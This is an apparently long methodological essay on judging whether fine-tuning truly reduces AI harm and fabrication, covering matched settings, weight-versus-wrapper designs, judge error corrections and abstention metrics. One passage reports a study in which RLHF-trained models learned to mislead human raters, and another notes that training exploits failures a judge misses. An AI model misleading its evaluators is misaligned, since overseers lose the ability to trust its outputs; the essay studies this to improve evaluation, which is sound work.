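Averaging several answers to the same prompt still estimates the rate per answer, but with less noise. Extra answers are most useful at higher temperatures. For the small Llama model that Larsen studied most closely, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

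The tester also has to count the same unit for every model. In Fan and colleagues' tests on legal questions, Opus 4.5's fabrication rate *per claim* was 46.2% at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high effort. But the model made more claims at high effort, so the number of false claims among those checked rose from about 550 to about 650.

### Identical settings or each model's best?

Researchers disagree about whether a fair test uses identical settings. Some favor them because any remaining difference must then come from the models, or from how each model reacts to those settings. But the models may have learned different formats. For example, safety fine-tuning can teach a model to reason in a special section before it answers. A harness built for the starting model might then cut the answer off or score the wrong part.

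Zhao and colleagues gave 14 models a prompt that told them to answer only when they were sure. Two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. This let them study how reasoning affected the two models' errors, but it made those models' error rates no longer comparable with those of the other twelve.

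Hochlehnert and colleagues argue for tuning the temperature and a related sampling setting separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across all tests. Changing the temperature alone moved some of their mathematics scores by up to 15 points, so a single shared value could favor one model by accident.

However, tuning lets the tester favor the treated model, even unintentionally. If ten settings are equally safe and each measured failure rate has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest of the ten will be about 3 points too low on average. A developer who tries ten settings on the treated model and one on the starting model would report that error as an improvement. Building the harness around one model is a subtler form of tuning. Gringras built the harness mainly with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, and warns that this may have given that model an advantage.

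The best sampling settings are harder to define for safety than for mathematics. The temperature that produces the fewest harmful answers may also make the text too dull or repetitive for customers. Evaluators should therefore tune the settings for ordinary usefulness or use those the developer recommends to customers.

A workable compromise is to tune each model with equal effort on prompts outside the test. The tester draws up one list of templates, temperatures and system prompts, tries the whole list on every model, and picks each model's settings by the same rule. The tester then runs the final test on new prompts and reports results under both identical and tuned settings. *BlindToChange* (2026) does something similar with search tools, running models both in their own companies' harnesses and in a shared one. The companies' harnesses include features that real users get, but they differ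 too much for a direct comparison and reveal less about what the model searched for.

For attribution, the result under identical settings should usually come first, because a starting model and its fine-tuned copy normally use the same template. If the improvement appears only after the developer tunes the settings, the developer needs to find out which setting produced it. Adding more prompts won't show this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that a larger sample of prompts reduces the sampling error but not the effect of a fixed choice such as temperature. The tester has to repeat the comparison at other values of the setting.

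### When the weights and the wrapper change together

Companies often release new weights together with a new system prompt and new filters, which are part of the *wrapper* (everything in the product that surrounds the weights). Comparing the old product with the new one can't show which of these changes made it safer, even if the tester uses the same test prompts and scoring for both.

A crossed design separates them by testing the old and new weights with both the old and the new wrapper. These are invented failure rates on harmful requests:

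| | Old wrapper | New wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20% | 8% |
| New weights | 12% | 6% |

The new product's failure rate is 14 points lower than the old one's. The new weights lower the rate by 8 points with the old wrapper but by only 2 with the new wrapper. The new wrapper lowers it by 12 points with the old weights and by 6 with the new ones. The weights and the wrapper evidently prevent many of the same failures, so the 8-point and 12-point reductions from changing each one alone add up to 20 points, more than the 14-point reduction from changing both. Statisticians call this 6-point difference an interaction.

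If we average over the two rows and columns, we attribute 5 points to the weights and 9 to the wrapper, which do add up to 14. This is a reasonable summary, but no user gets the average effect, because each one uses a particular combination of weights and wrapper. As in the earlier example of a safety prompt, the training has a larger effect for customers who run the weights without the new wrapper.

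Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average effect. With 1,000 separately drawn prompts in each of the four cells, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points for the average effect of the weights and about 4 points for the interaction. Using the same prompts in all four cells usually narrows both margins.

Real interactions can be much larger than this one. In Usman's experiments, a system prompt that told models not to guess cut fabrication in free text from 39% to 4%. When the answer format had required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, though each model had only ten trials. Gringras found that the question-splitting scaffold made Opus 4.6 give in to users' opinions more often, by 16.8 points, and Llama 4 less often, by 18.8 points, while the average across models hardly changed.

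Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for testing the missing combinations of model and scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyzed 166 test runs of coding agents, many of which used a model or a scaffold that appeared nowhere else. The analysis attributed 38% of the variation in ability to the scaffolds, but for many runs the split between model and scaffold came mostly from the statistical model's assumptions. Among models and scaffolds that each appeared in at least two combinations, scaffolds accounted for 14% of the variation, models for 81%, and particular pairings for the remaining 5%. These figures describe coding skill, so the shares for safety could be quite different.

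Treating the system prompt and the filters as separate parts gives eight combinations instead of four. A developer can save work by generating answers for the four combinations of weights and system prompt, then running the old and new filters over the saved requests and answers. This doesn't work if a blocked answer makes the product try again, because the saved data won't contain the second attempt.

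Some combinations may not work. If the new system prompt refers to tools that the old weights never learned to use, the old model may produce gibberish, which looks harmless in a safety test even though it is useless. The developer should then cross only the parts that both models can use, such as the safety instructions and the filters.

Outside testers usually have only the old product and the new one, and sometimes only the new one. If the company also sells access to both sets of weights without the consumer wrapper, testers can compare those, as long as no hidden filter remains. Otherwise they can report that the product as a whole became safer, but not how much of the improvement came from the training.

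## Does the judge score every model's answers equally well?

A matched harness sends every model's answers to the same judge, but the judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. This *differential judge error* can make two equally safe models look different. Fine-tuning is a likely cause because it changes the length, tone and format of answers, which can affect the judge's scores. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a screening test works better on one group of patients than on another.

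### How unequal errors create a false difference

Let *a* be a model's true failure rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The answers it flags are a mixture of caught failures and false alarms, so

expected measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail 50% of the time. The judge grades 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet it reports failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. It catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The judge is stricter with the second system, even though its overall accuracy is the same for both.

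Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's style but leaves its true failure rate at 10%, and the judge misses more failures in the new style.

| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of failures caught (TPR) | 90% | 70% |
| Share of good answers wrongly flagged (FPR) | 5% | 2% |
| Caught failures, as a share of all answers | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| False alarms, as a share of all answers | 4.5% | 1.8% |
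| Measured failure rate | 13.5% | 8.8% |

The developer would report that training had cut failures by a third. Of the 4.7-point drop, 2.0 points are failures that the judge no longer catches, and 2.7 points are false alarms that it no longer raises. So the model can appear to improve even when the judge has only become better at recognizing good answers. Checking only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 94.5% on the old style and 95.2% on the new one.

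False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six language models as judges of AI agents that work with medical records. If 1% of the agents' runs contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. Suppose a judge catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers. A model that fails 1% of the time would then have a measured failure rate of about 3.8%. If training makes the model's good answers easier to recognize, so that the judge wrongly flags only 1% of them, the measured rate falls to about 1.8%, although the model fails as often as before.

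A judge with the same TPR and FPR on both models won't create a difference between two equally safe models, but it will shrink a real difference to TPR − FPR times its true size. The automated evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a perfectly safe model would have a measured failure rate of 38%, and a real improvement of 10 points would be measured as 4.6. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference, which is meant to offset part of this error, but its developers warn that the error may not cancel because it may vary between systems.

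### How much judges' error rates vary

Chouldechova and colleagues collected examples from published safety tests. In one, the researchers noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm, and that this rarely happened with other models. Few studies report the judge's accuracy on each model, so similar errors could easily go unnoticed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models. The models were under five kinds of attack, or methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on the model. When the harmful requests were unaltered, one judge correctly labeled 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger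 Gemma model.

These figures cover only part of a safety test, because people labeled only the answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that nearly any judge gets right. It also means the study can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

The errors were still large enough to change a ranking. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate. It came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. Because Best-of-N makes so many attempts, even a low rate of false alarms can produce many of them.

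The most direct evidence about fine-tuning comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four small models on five harmless datasets, then asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. One of the datasets, ARC, consists of school science questions with one-letter answers. After training on it, a Qwen model with four billion weights tended to answer the unsafe questions with single letters too, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. The model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Much of this increase was probably judge error, because a single letter gives no harmful information.

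The same error can make a safety method look more effective than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, which limits how far fine-tuning can move a model away from its earlier safety training. With SafeLoRA, the same Qwen model's measured rate after training on ARC was as low as 4.5%. But SafeLoRA also made the replies more coherent, so safer behavior can't explain all of the 44-point gap. They recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, next to safety scores. High perplexity is a warning that the replies may be gibberish and the judge's verdicts unreliable.

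Their conclusions also depended on which judge and questions they used. As they trained a small Llama model for longer, Llama Guard flagged fewer answers as harmful, while a second judge counted more answers as complying with the request. The judges could both be right, since a model can answer a dangerous question with harmless general information. After training on school mathematics, a larger Llama model was safer than before on one set of questions and less safe on another.

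Judges also disagree about what counts as safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six language models judge the same answers from GPT-4o mini. The judges' agreement on whether English answers were safe was 0.60 for violence and other overt harms, but −0.04 for advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers in the second group unsafe on the ground that an AI model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were more lenient.

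Rewording an answer could also change a judge's verdict. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs of reworded versions of the same answer, its safety verdicts matched for only 78% of the pairs. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, because the rewordings included more confident and more cautious versions, and confident financial advice can be more dangerous. But fine-tuning often changes the tone of a model's answers in the same way. The study had no human labels and used answers from only one model, so it shows that judges are unstable, but not which verdicts were wrong or how error rates differ between models.

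Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured how much judge error distorted a comparison between prompts. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged fabrications. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Both rates come from small numbers of answers, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant.

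The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases. The automatic scorer's labels showed that a follow-up prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised fabrication by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. The reference rater's labels showed an increase of only 2.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. In another comparison, the scorer's and rater's results differed by less than half a point. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the 2.3-point figure is not certain, although a second rater gave the same figure.

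### Measuring the judge's errors on each model

To find out whether the judge is equally accurate on two models, the developer needs human labels on answers from both. Raters should label a random sample of each model's test answers, including ones the judge passed, because labels on flagged answers alone can't show how many failures the judge missed. The developer should report the true positive rate and false positive rate for each model separately, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

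This takes more labels than most developers collect. Crayton estimates that reliably detecting a difference between false positive rates of around 20% and 30% takes about 292 good answers per group. The TPR is even harder to measure because a random sample of 200 answers from a model that fails 10% of the time contains only about 20 failures.

One way to get more failures is to introduce them deliberately. Ghafouri made 416 faulty records by copying correct records of AI agents' work in a simulated hospital system and adding one known error to each copy, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six judges then scored the faulty and correct versions separately. Their average TPR − FPR was 0.75 when they saw the full record, including the agent's reasoning. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not distinguish correct records from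 faulty ones.

Fabricated values were the hardest errors to catch. When an agent reported a clinical value that contradicted the patient's record, TPR − FPR was only 0.45. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's own explanation mentioned the contradiction.

A developer could plant the same false claims in answers from the starting model and the treated model, then check whether the judge catches them equally often. This takes less effort than waiting for rare failures. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so they work better for comparing the judge's performance on two styles than for estimating its true positive rate in a real test.

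The raters and the judge also need the same definition of failure. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the reference label recorded whether an answer repeated one particular false claim, while the judges looked for any factual error. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that 22 were other factual errors, two were mistakes in the label and one was unclear. With labels like these, if a model makes more errors because its answers contain more claims, the judge could seem to raise more false alarms on that model.

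Blinding prevents another source of bias, which is that a rater who knows which answers came from the safety-trained model may give them the benefit of the doubt. The developer should remove model names, mix the answers in random order and give each rater answers from every model. Crayton also hid the study's hypotheses and the automatic scorer's verdicts from the raters, so they couldn't simply agree with the scorer. Blinding can't help if a rater recognizes a model by its style, or if the judge misreads that style.

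Some research has found that language models favor their own writing when they judge answers. Ghafouri saw signs of a similar preference for agents from the judge's own model family, but it disappeared after she accounted for the types of error. Such a preference should matter less when comparing a starting model with its fine-tuned copy, since both come from the same family. It could still skew the comparison if the developer trained the copy on answers written by the judge.

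### Correcting the scores

With the judge's error rates in hand, the developer can solve the equation above for the true failure rate:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In the worked example, it gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10% for the old style and (8.8 − 2) / (70 − 2) = 10% for the new one, so the false improvement disappears.

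Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and add a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as about the test score. Let *p* be the measured failure rate on *n* test answers, and let the labeled sample contain *m*₀ good answers and *m*₁ failures. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

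[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction, with small adjustments for small samples. Running more test prompts reduces only the first term, while reducing the other two requires more human labels. When failures are rare, *a*² is tiny and the false positive rate usually matters most, so the optimal split that Lee and colleagues derive puts most labels on good answers.

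The table shows the result each method would give on average in the worked example, where the true improvement is zero. Each model has 1,000 test answers and a separate random sample of 200 human-labeled answers. The figures assume the human labels are correct.

| Method | Estimated fall in failures (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | 4.7 | ±2.8 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | 0 | ±6.5 |
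| Correction with the starting model's error rates for both | 5.5 | ±3.4 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±5.9 |
| Human labels adjusted by the judge's scores (PPI++) | 0 | ±4.4 |

The raw scores show a statistically significant improvement that doesn't exist. Correcting each model's score for the judge's error rates on that model's answers removes the false improvement, but the margin of error is wider than if the developer had ignored the judge and just counted failures in the 200 labeled answers. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat the same number of human labels used alone. On another benchmark, a judge was accurate enough.

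The last row uses PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in the labeled sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge flags more or fewer answers in the full test than in that sample. In simulations, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this method worked much better than the standard correction when the judge was poor. Lee and colleagues object that such methods are biased if the labeled answers have a different failure rate from the test answers, as they might in an old labeled set. The objection doesn't apply when the labels come from a random sample of each model's own test answers. PPI++ with labels sampled this way is probably the best choice for comparing a starting model with its treated copy.

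### When correction fails

Using one set of error rates for both models halves the labeling work, but it increases the false improvement in the example. If the developer labels only the starting model's answers, the correction turns the treated model's 8.8% into 4.5%, and the false improvement grows from a third to more than half.

Fiedler found large differences in how well a judge scores different real models' answers. When Mistral Large judged biology answers from two small models, its true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In one of the biology comparisons, applying the same correction to both models ranked the better one below the worse one with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the same judge's values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could have been due to chance. So a judge that scores two models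 about equally well on one subject may not do so on another.

The formula is also unreliable when TPR − FPR is small, because it divides by that difference. A difference of 0.09 magnifies any error in the measured rate about elevenfold. The interval for the 0.09 figure also included zero, so the judge's verdicts may have carried no information about that model's answers. The only remedies are a better judge or more human labels.

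Even with a good judge, a small labeled sample can make the correction for its errors too uncertain to use. For one comparison, Crayton estimated the scorer's error rates from 48 answers per prompt. The correction reduced the apparent effect from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labeling the matched cases directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labeled sample as in the test. Lee and colleagues note that this can fail if the length or style of answers affects the judge's scores and differs between the two sets. They suggest, for example, estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. The same approach could work for different kinds of harm, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were more accurate on some kinds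 than on others, but each division leaves fewer labels per group.

### New judges and judges used in training

When a new judge replaces an old one, the developer can rescore the old model's saved answers without running that model again. The old judge's error rates don't apply to the new judge, but the developer can measure the new judge's error rates with the same human labels, because those labels describe the answers and don't depend on the judge.

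The judge that scores the final test should not be the one that rewarded the model during training. Training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including failures it misses, so the judge may catch a smaller share of the treated model's failures than of the starting model's. Using a judge to choose the best of several trained versions creates a milder form of the same problem.

A different automatic judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that on some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. On answers that all the other judges misjudged, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%. In Ghafouri's tests, the best single judge had a TPR − FPR of 0.81, and combining all six judges raised it only to about 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped.

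Training can mislead human raters too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's error rates on a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are expected to approve of. After training, error rates rose for 71% to 76% of the people who evaluated answers to questions and for 90% of those who evaluated programs. On the question-answering tasks, people used the full three minutes allowed for both versions of the model, so they had not become careless. Raters who check for fabrication therefore need enough time and access to the cited sources to verify claims instead of judging how convincing they sound.

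## Did fabrication and harm fall, or did the model answer less?

Even if a judge marks every answer correctly, researchers still have to decide how to turn the marks into a score. A model can state fewer falsehoods because it has learned more facts, has become better at recognizing what it doesn't know, or answers fewer questions. Researchers call declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", *abstention*, and the share of questions a model attempts its *coverage*. Measuring harm raises the same problem, because a model that refuses more requests of every kind will also help with fewer harmful ones.

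### Three error rates that can disagree

On a test of short factual questions, testers usually grade each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. They use wrong answers as a stand-in for fabrication, although some are ordinary mistakes. They can divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions, of questions the model attempted, or of questions it did not get right.

Suppose a starting model attempts 90 of 100 questions and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The table compares it with three possible treated models.

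| | Starting model | Abstains on 30 more at random | Abstains on its 30 least certain answers | Learns new facts and guesses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 33 | 42 | 65 |
| Wrong | 40 | 27 | 18 | 30 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong, per question | 40% | 27% | 18% | 30% |
| Wrong, per attempt | 44% | 44% | 30% | 32% |
| Wrong, among questions not answered correctly | 80% | 40% | 31% | 86% |

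The model that abstains at random gives up about 17 right answers to avoid 13 wrong ones. It is no better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't, but its wrong answers per question fall by a third, and the share of wrong answers among questions it didn't answer correctly falls by half. Only its error rate per attempt does not improve.

The model in the last column gives 15 more right answers than the starting model and 10 fewer wrong ones. But its wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly rise from 80% to 86%, because it guesses at nearly every question it can't answer correctly.

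*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) calls this last rate the hallucination rate. Its test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software, and the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. But both models were wrong on 55% to 60% of the questions they attempted, leaving out partly correct answers.

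Haiku had less knowledge than GPT-5 but was about as accurate on the questions it attempted, so it probably abstained more often on questions it would have gotten wrong. Measuring how well it did this would require making it answer every question.

The test's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Wrong guesses lower this *net score*, but a model that never answered would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested.

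Different models lead on different measures in the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which came out in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so it is wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is a tiny model that can't have memorized many specialized facts, so it probably abstains on most of the test. Its low rate may reflect honest behavior, but few people would prefer the model to Fable 5.2 as a source of information.

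Version 1.1 also dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

### Claims in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some invented, so testers usually score the claims separately. In the HalluHard test, Fan and colleagues told models to cite a source for every factual claim. A program then extracted claims from the answers, fetched the cited documents and checked the claims against them. A claim failed if its source did not exist as cited or did not support it.

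The two kinds of failure can change by very different proportions. On research questions, web search cut the share of GPT-5.2 with reasoning's claims that had a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A developer who checked only whether the cited papers existed would conclude that the model had nearly stopped fabricating. For Claude Opus 4.5, search substantially reduced both bad references, from 38.6% to 7.0%, and unsupported content, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Opus with search had the lowest overall failure rate of any model in the February 2026 results.

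A model can lower its rate of unsupported claims by saying less. Fan and colleagues tried to limit this by checking five randomly chosen claims from each answer, which gives short and long answers similar weight. But a random sample has the same expected failure rate as the full answer, so a model that leaves out its riskier claims still scores better.

Leaving out risky claims may be what the reader needs. Suppose an answer has ten safe claims, one of them unsupported, and five risky claims, four of them unsupported. Dropping the risky claims cuts the failure rate from 33% to 10% and removes only one supported claim. If the model instead cut its answer to two obvious facts, the failure rate might fall to zero, but the answer would be nearly useless. Reporting the number of supported claims per answer distinguishes these cases.

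For programming, Fan and colleagues marked an entire answer as a failure if it used any invented package or function. Longer programs have more chances to fail under this rule, so a treated model may seem more honest just because it writes shorter programs.

### Better abstention or just more of it

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how a model's error rate changes as it answers more or fewer questions. The tester ranks the model's answers from most to least confident, then calculates the share of wrong answers (the risk) among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on (the coverage). Risk falls as coverage falls if the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers, and the curve is flat if confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

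Suppose we rank the starting model's 90 answers by confidence, and 27 of the top 30 are right, 15 of the middle 30 and 8 of the bottom 30. Its error rate is 44% if it gives all 90 answers, 30% if it gives only the top 60 and 10% if it gives only the top 30.

Suppose the fine-tuned model attempts 60 questions. If it gets 27 wrong, it has done no better than abstaining at random. If it gets 18 wrong, it has matched what the starting model could have done by withholding its least confident answers, so training has moved the threshold for answering but may not have made the model's confidence a better predictor of whether its answers are correct. Fewer than 18 wrong answers, by more than chance would explain, would indicate that training either added new facts or made the model's confidence a better predictor. To tell these apart, the tester can require both models to answer every question. If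 they are then equally accurate, the improvement came from the better match between confidence and correctness.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, per attempt | 76% | 54% |

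If o4-mini had answered only a random 48% of the questions, it would have been wrong on about 36% of the full set and right on about 12%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and right on 22%, which is considerably better than random abstention. The table can't show whether o4-mini could have done as well by withholding its least confident answers. The models also differ in much more than their training against fabrication, so the comparison doesn't isolate that training's effect.

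Drawing the curve requires a measure of the model's confidence. A tester can ask the model for a percentage, use the probability it assigns to its own words, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Ordinary hedging, such as "I think" or "probably", is a poor measure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. Someone who used hedging to pick the wrong answer from a pair of one right and one wrong would succeed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

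A judge should count a reply that commits to a specific answer as an attempt, even if the reply is hedged. If every hedged answer counted as an abstention, a treated model that put "I'm not certain, but" before the same false dates would seem to have stopped fabricating.

### When training makes a model answer more

Fine-tuning for reasoning often changes abstention in the opposite direction. Tu and colleagues used factual questions to compare general-purpose chat models with related models trained to reason. For each model, they counted the questions for which their program could not extract an answer. They then measured accuracy on the questions that both models in a comparison had attempted.

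| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
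| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The 14-billion-parameter reasoning models left about 1,000 fewer questions unanswered than the chat model, but they were slightly less accurate on the shared questions. The larger Qwen models showed the same fall in abstention, with almost no change in accuracy. An ordinary accuracy score, which counts only right answers, could still rise. If only 5% of 1,000 new answers were right, the model would gain 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones.

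DeepSeek-R1, the exception, also attempted more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but its accuracy on the shared questions was seven points higher. A fall in abstention therefore does not prove that training taught a model only to guess.

The last column measures *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers in which it is 70% confident. To calculate the expected calibration error, a tester groups the answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

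ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *n* is the total. An error of 0 is perfect. If Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was too confident in every group, its error of 0.598 means that its average confidence was about 72% on questions of which it got an eighth right. By the same reasoning, the average for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was about 80%.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. This weakness shows up as a flat risk-coverage curve.

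Accuracy on shared questions has a different flaw, which is that it doesn't measure how well the treated model chose what to withhold. In the earlier example, the starting model and the treated model that withholds its 30 least certain answers both get 42 of their 60 shared questions right, so the measure shows no change. But the treated model chose well, because the starting model got only 8 of the 30 withheld questions right, or 27%, compared with 70% of the shared ones. A developer can check this without new test runs by looking up the starting model's saved answers to every question that the treated model declined.

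Tu and colleagues caution that the number of attempts depends on how a program recognizes an answer. Some of the 1,136 questions counted as unanswered may have received answers in an unexpected format. Also, DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models from Qwen's pre-trained models, not from the Instruct versions, so those rows compare related models, not the same model before and after further training.

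### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual test scoring helps fabrication persist. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, and so they favor models that guess.

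A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, a model that is right with probability *p* expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

by answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, it pays to answer when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

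*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, since no single threshold suits every use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little damage, but a wrong answer about an elevator's weight limit may be dangerous.

In a test of this idea, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, checked whether the two answers to each question agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the prompt gave no scoring rule, this procedure reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

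When the prompt stated the penalty, the same procedure improved the score for every model at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. With no penalty, a variant that picked the better of the two answers also helped. Without the procedure, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering.

This experiment involved no training, but its design suits a before-and-after comparison. Testing the starting model and the treated model with several different penalties stated in the prompt gives several points on each model's risk-coverage curve. It also shows whether stating a penalty would have made the starting model abstain as sensibly as the treated one.

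### When abstaining is the improvement

A developer can fairly reply that more abstention was the purpose of the training. Kalai and colleagues show that some abstention is necessary because facts such as an obscure person's birthday follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the pre-training text appear only once, the pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A model that hasn't learned a fact and can't look it up can do no better than abstain.

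Abstaining more is worthwhile if the wrong answers avoided would have done more harm than the right answers lost would have done good. The break-even penalty for a wrong answer, relative to the value of a right one, is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. The model that withheld its 30 least certain answers lost 8 right answers and avoided 22 wrong ones, so the change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 0.36 times as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5-thinking-mini's accuracy was 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but its error rate was 49 points lower, so its break-even penalty is only 0.04.

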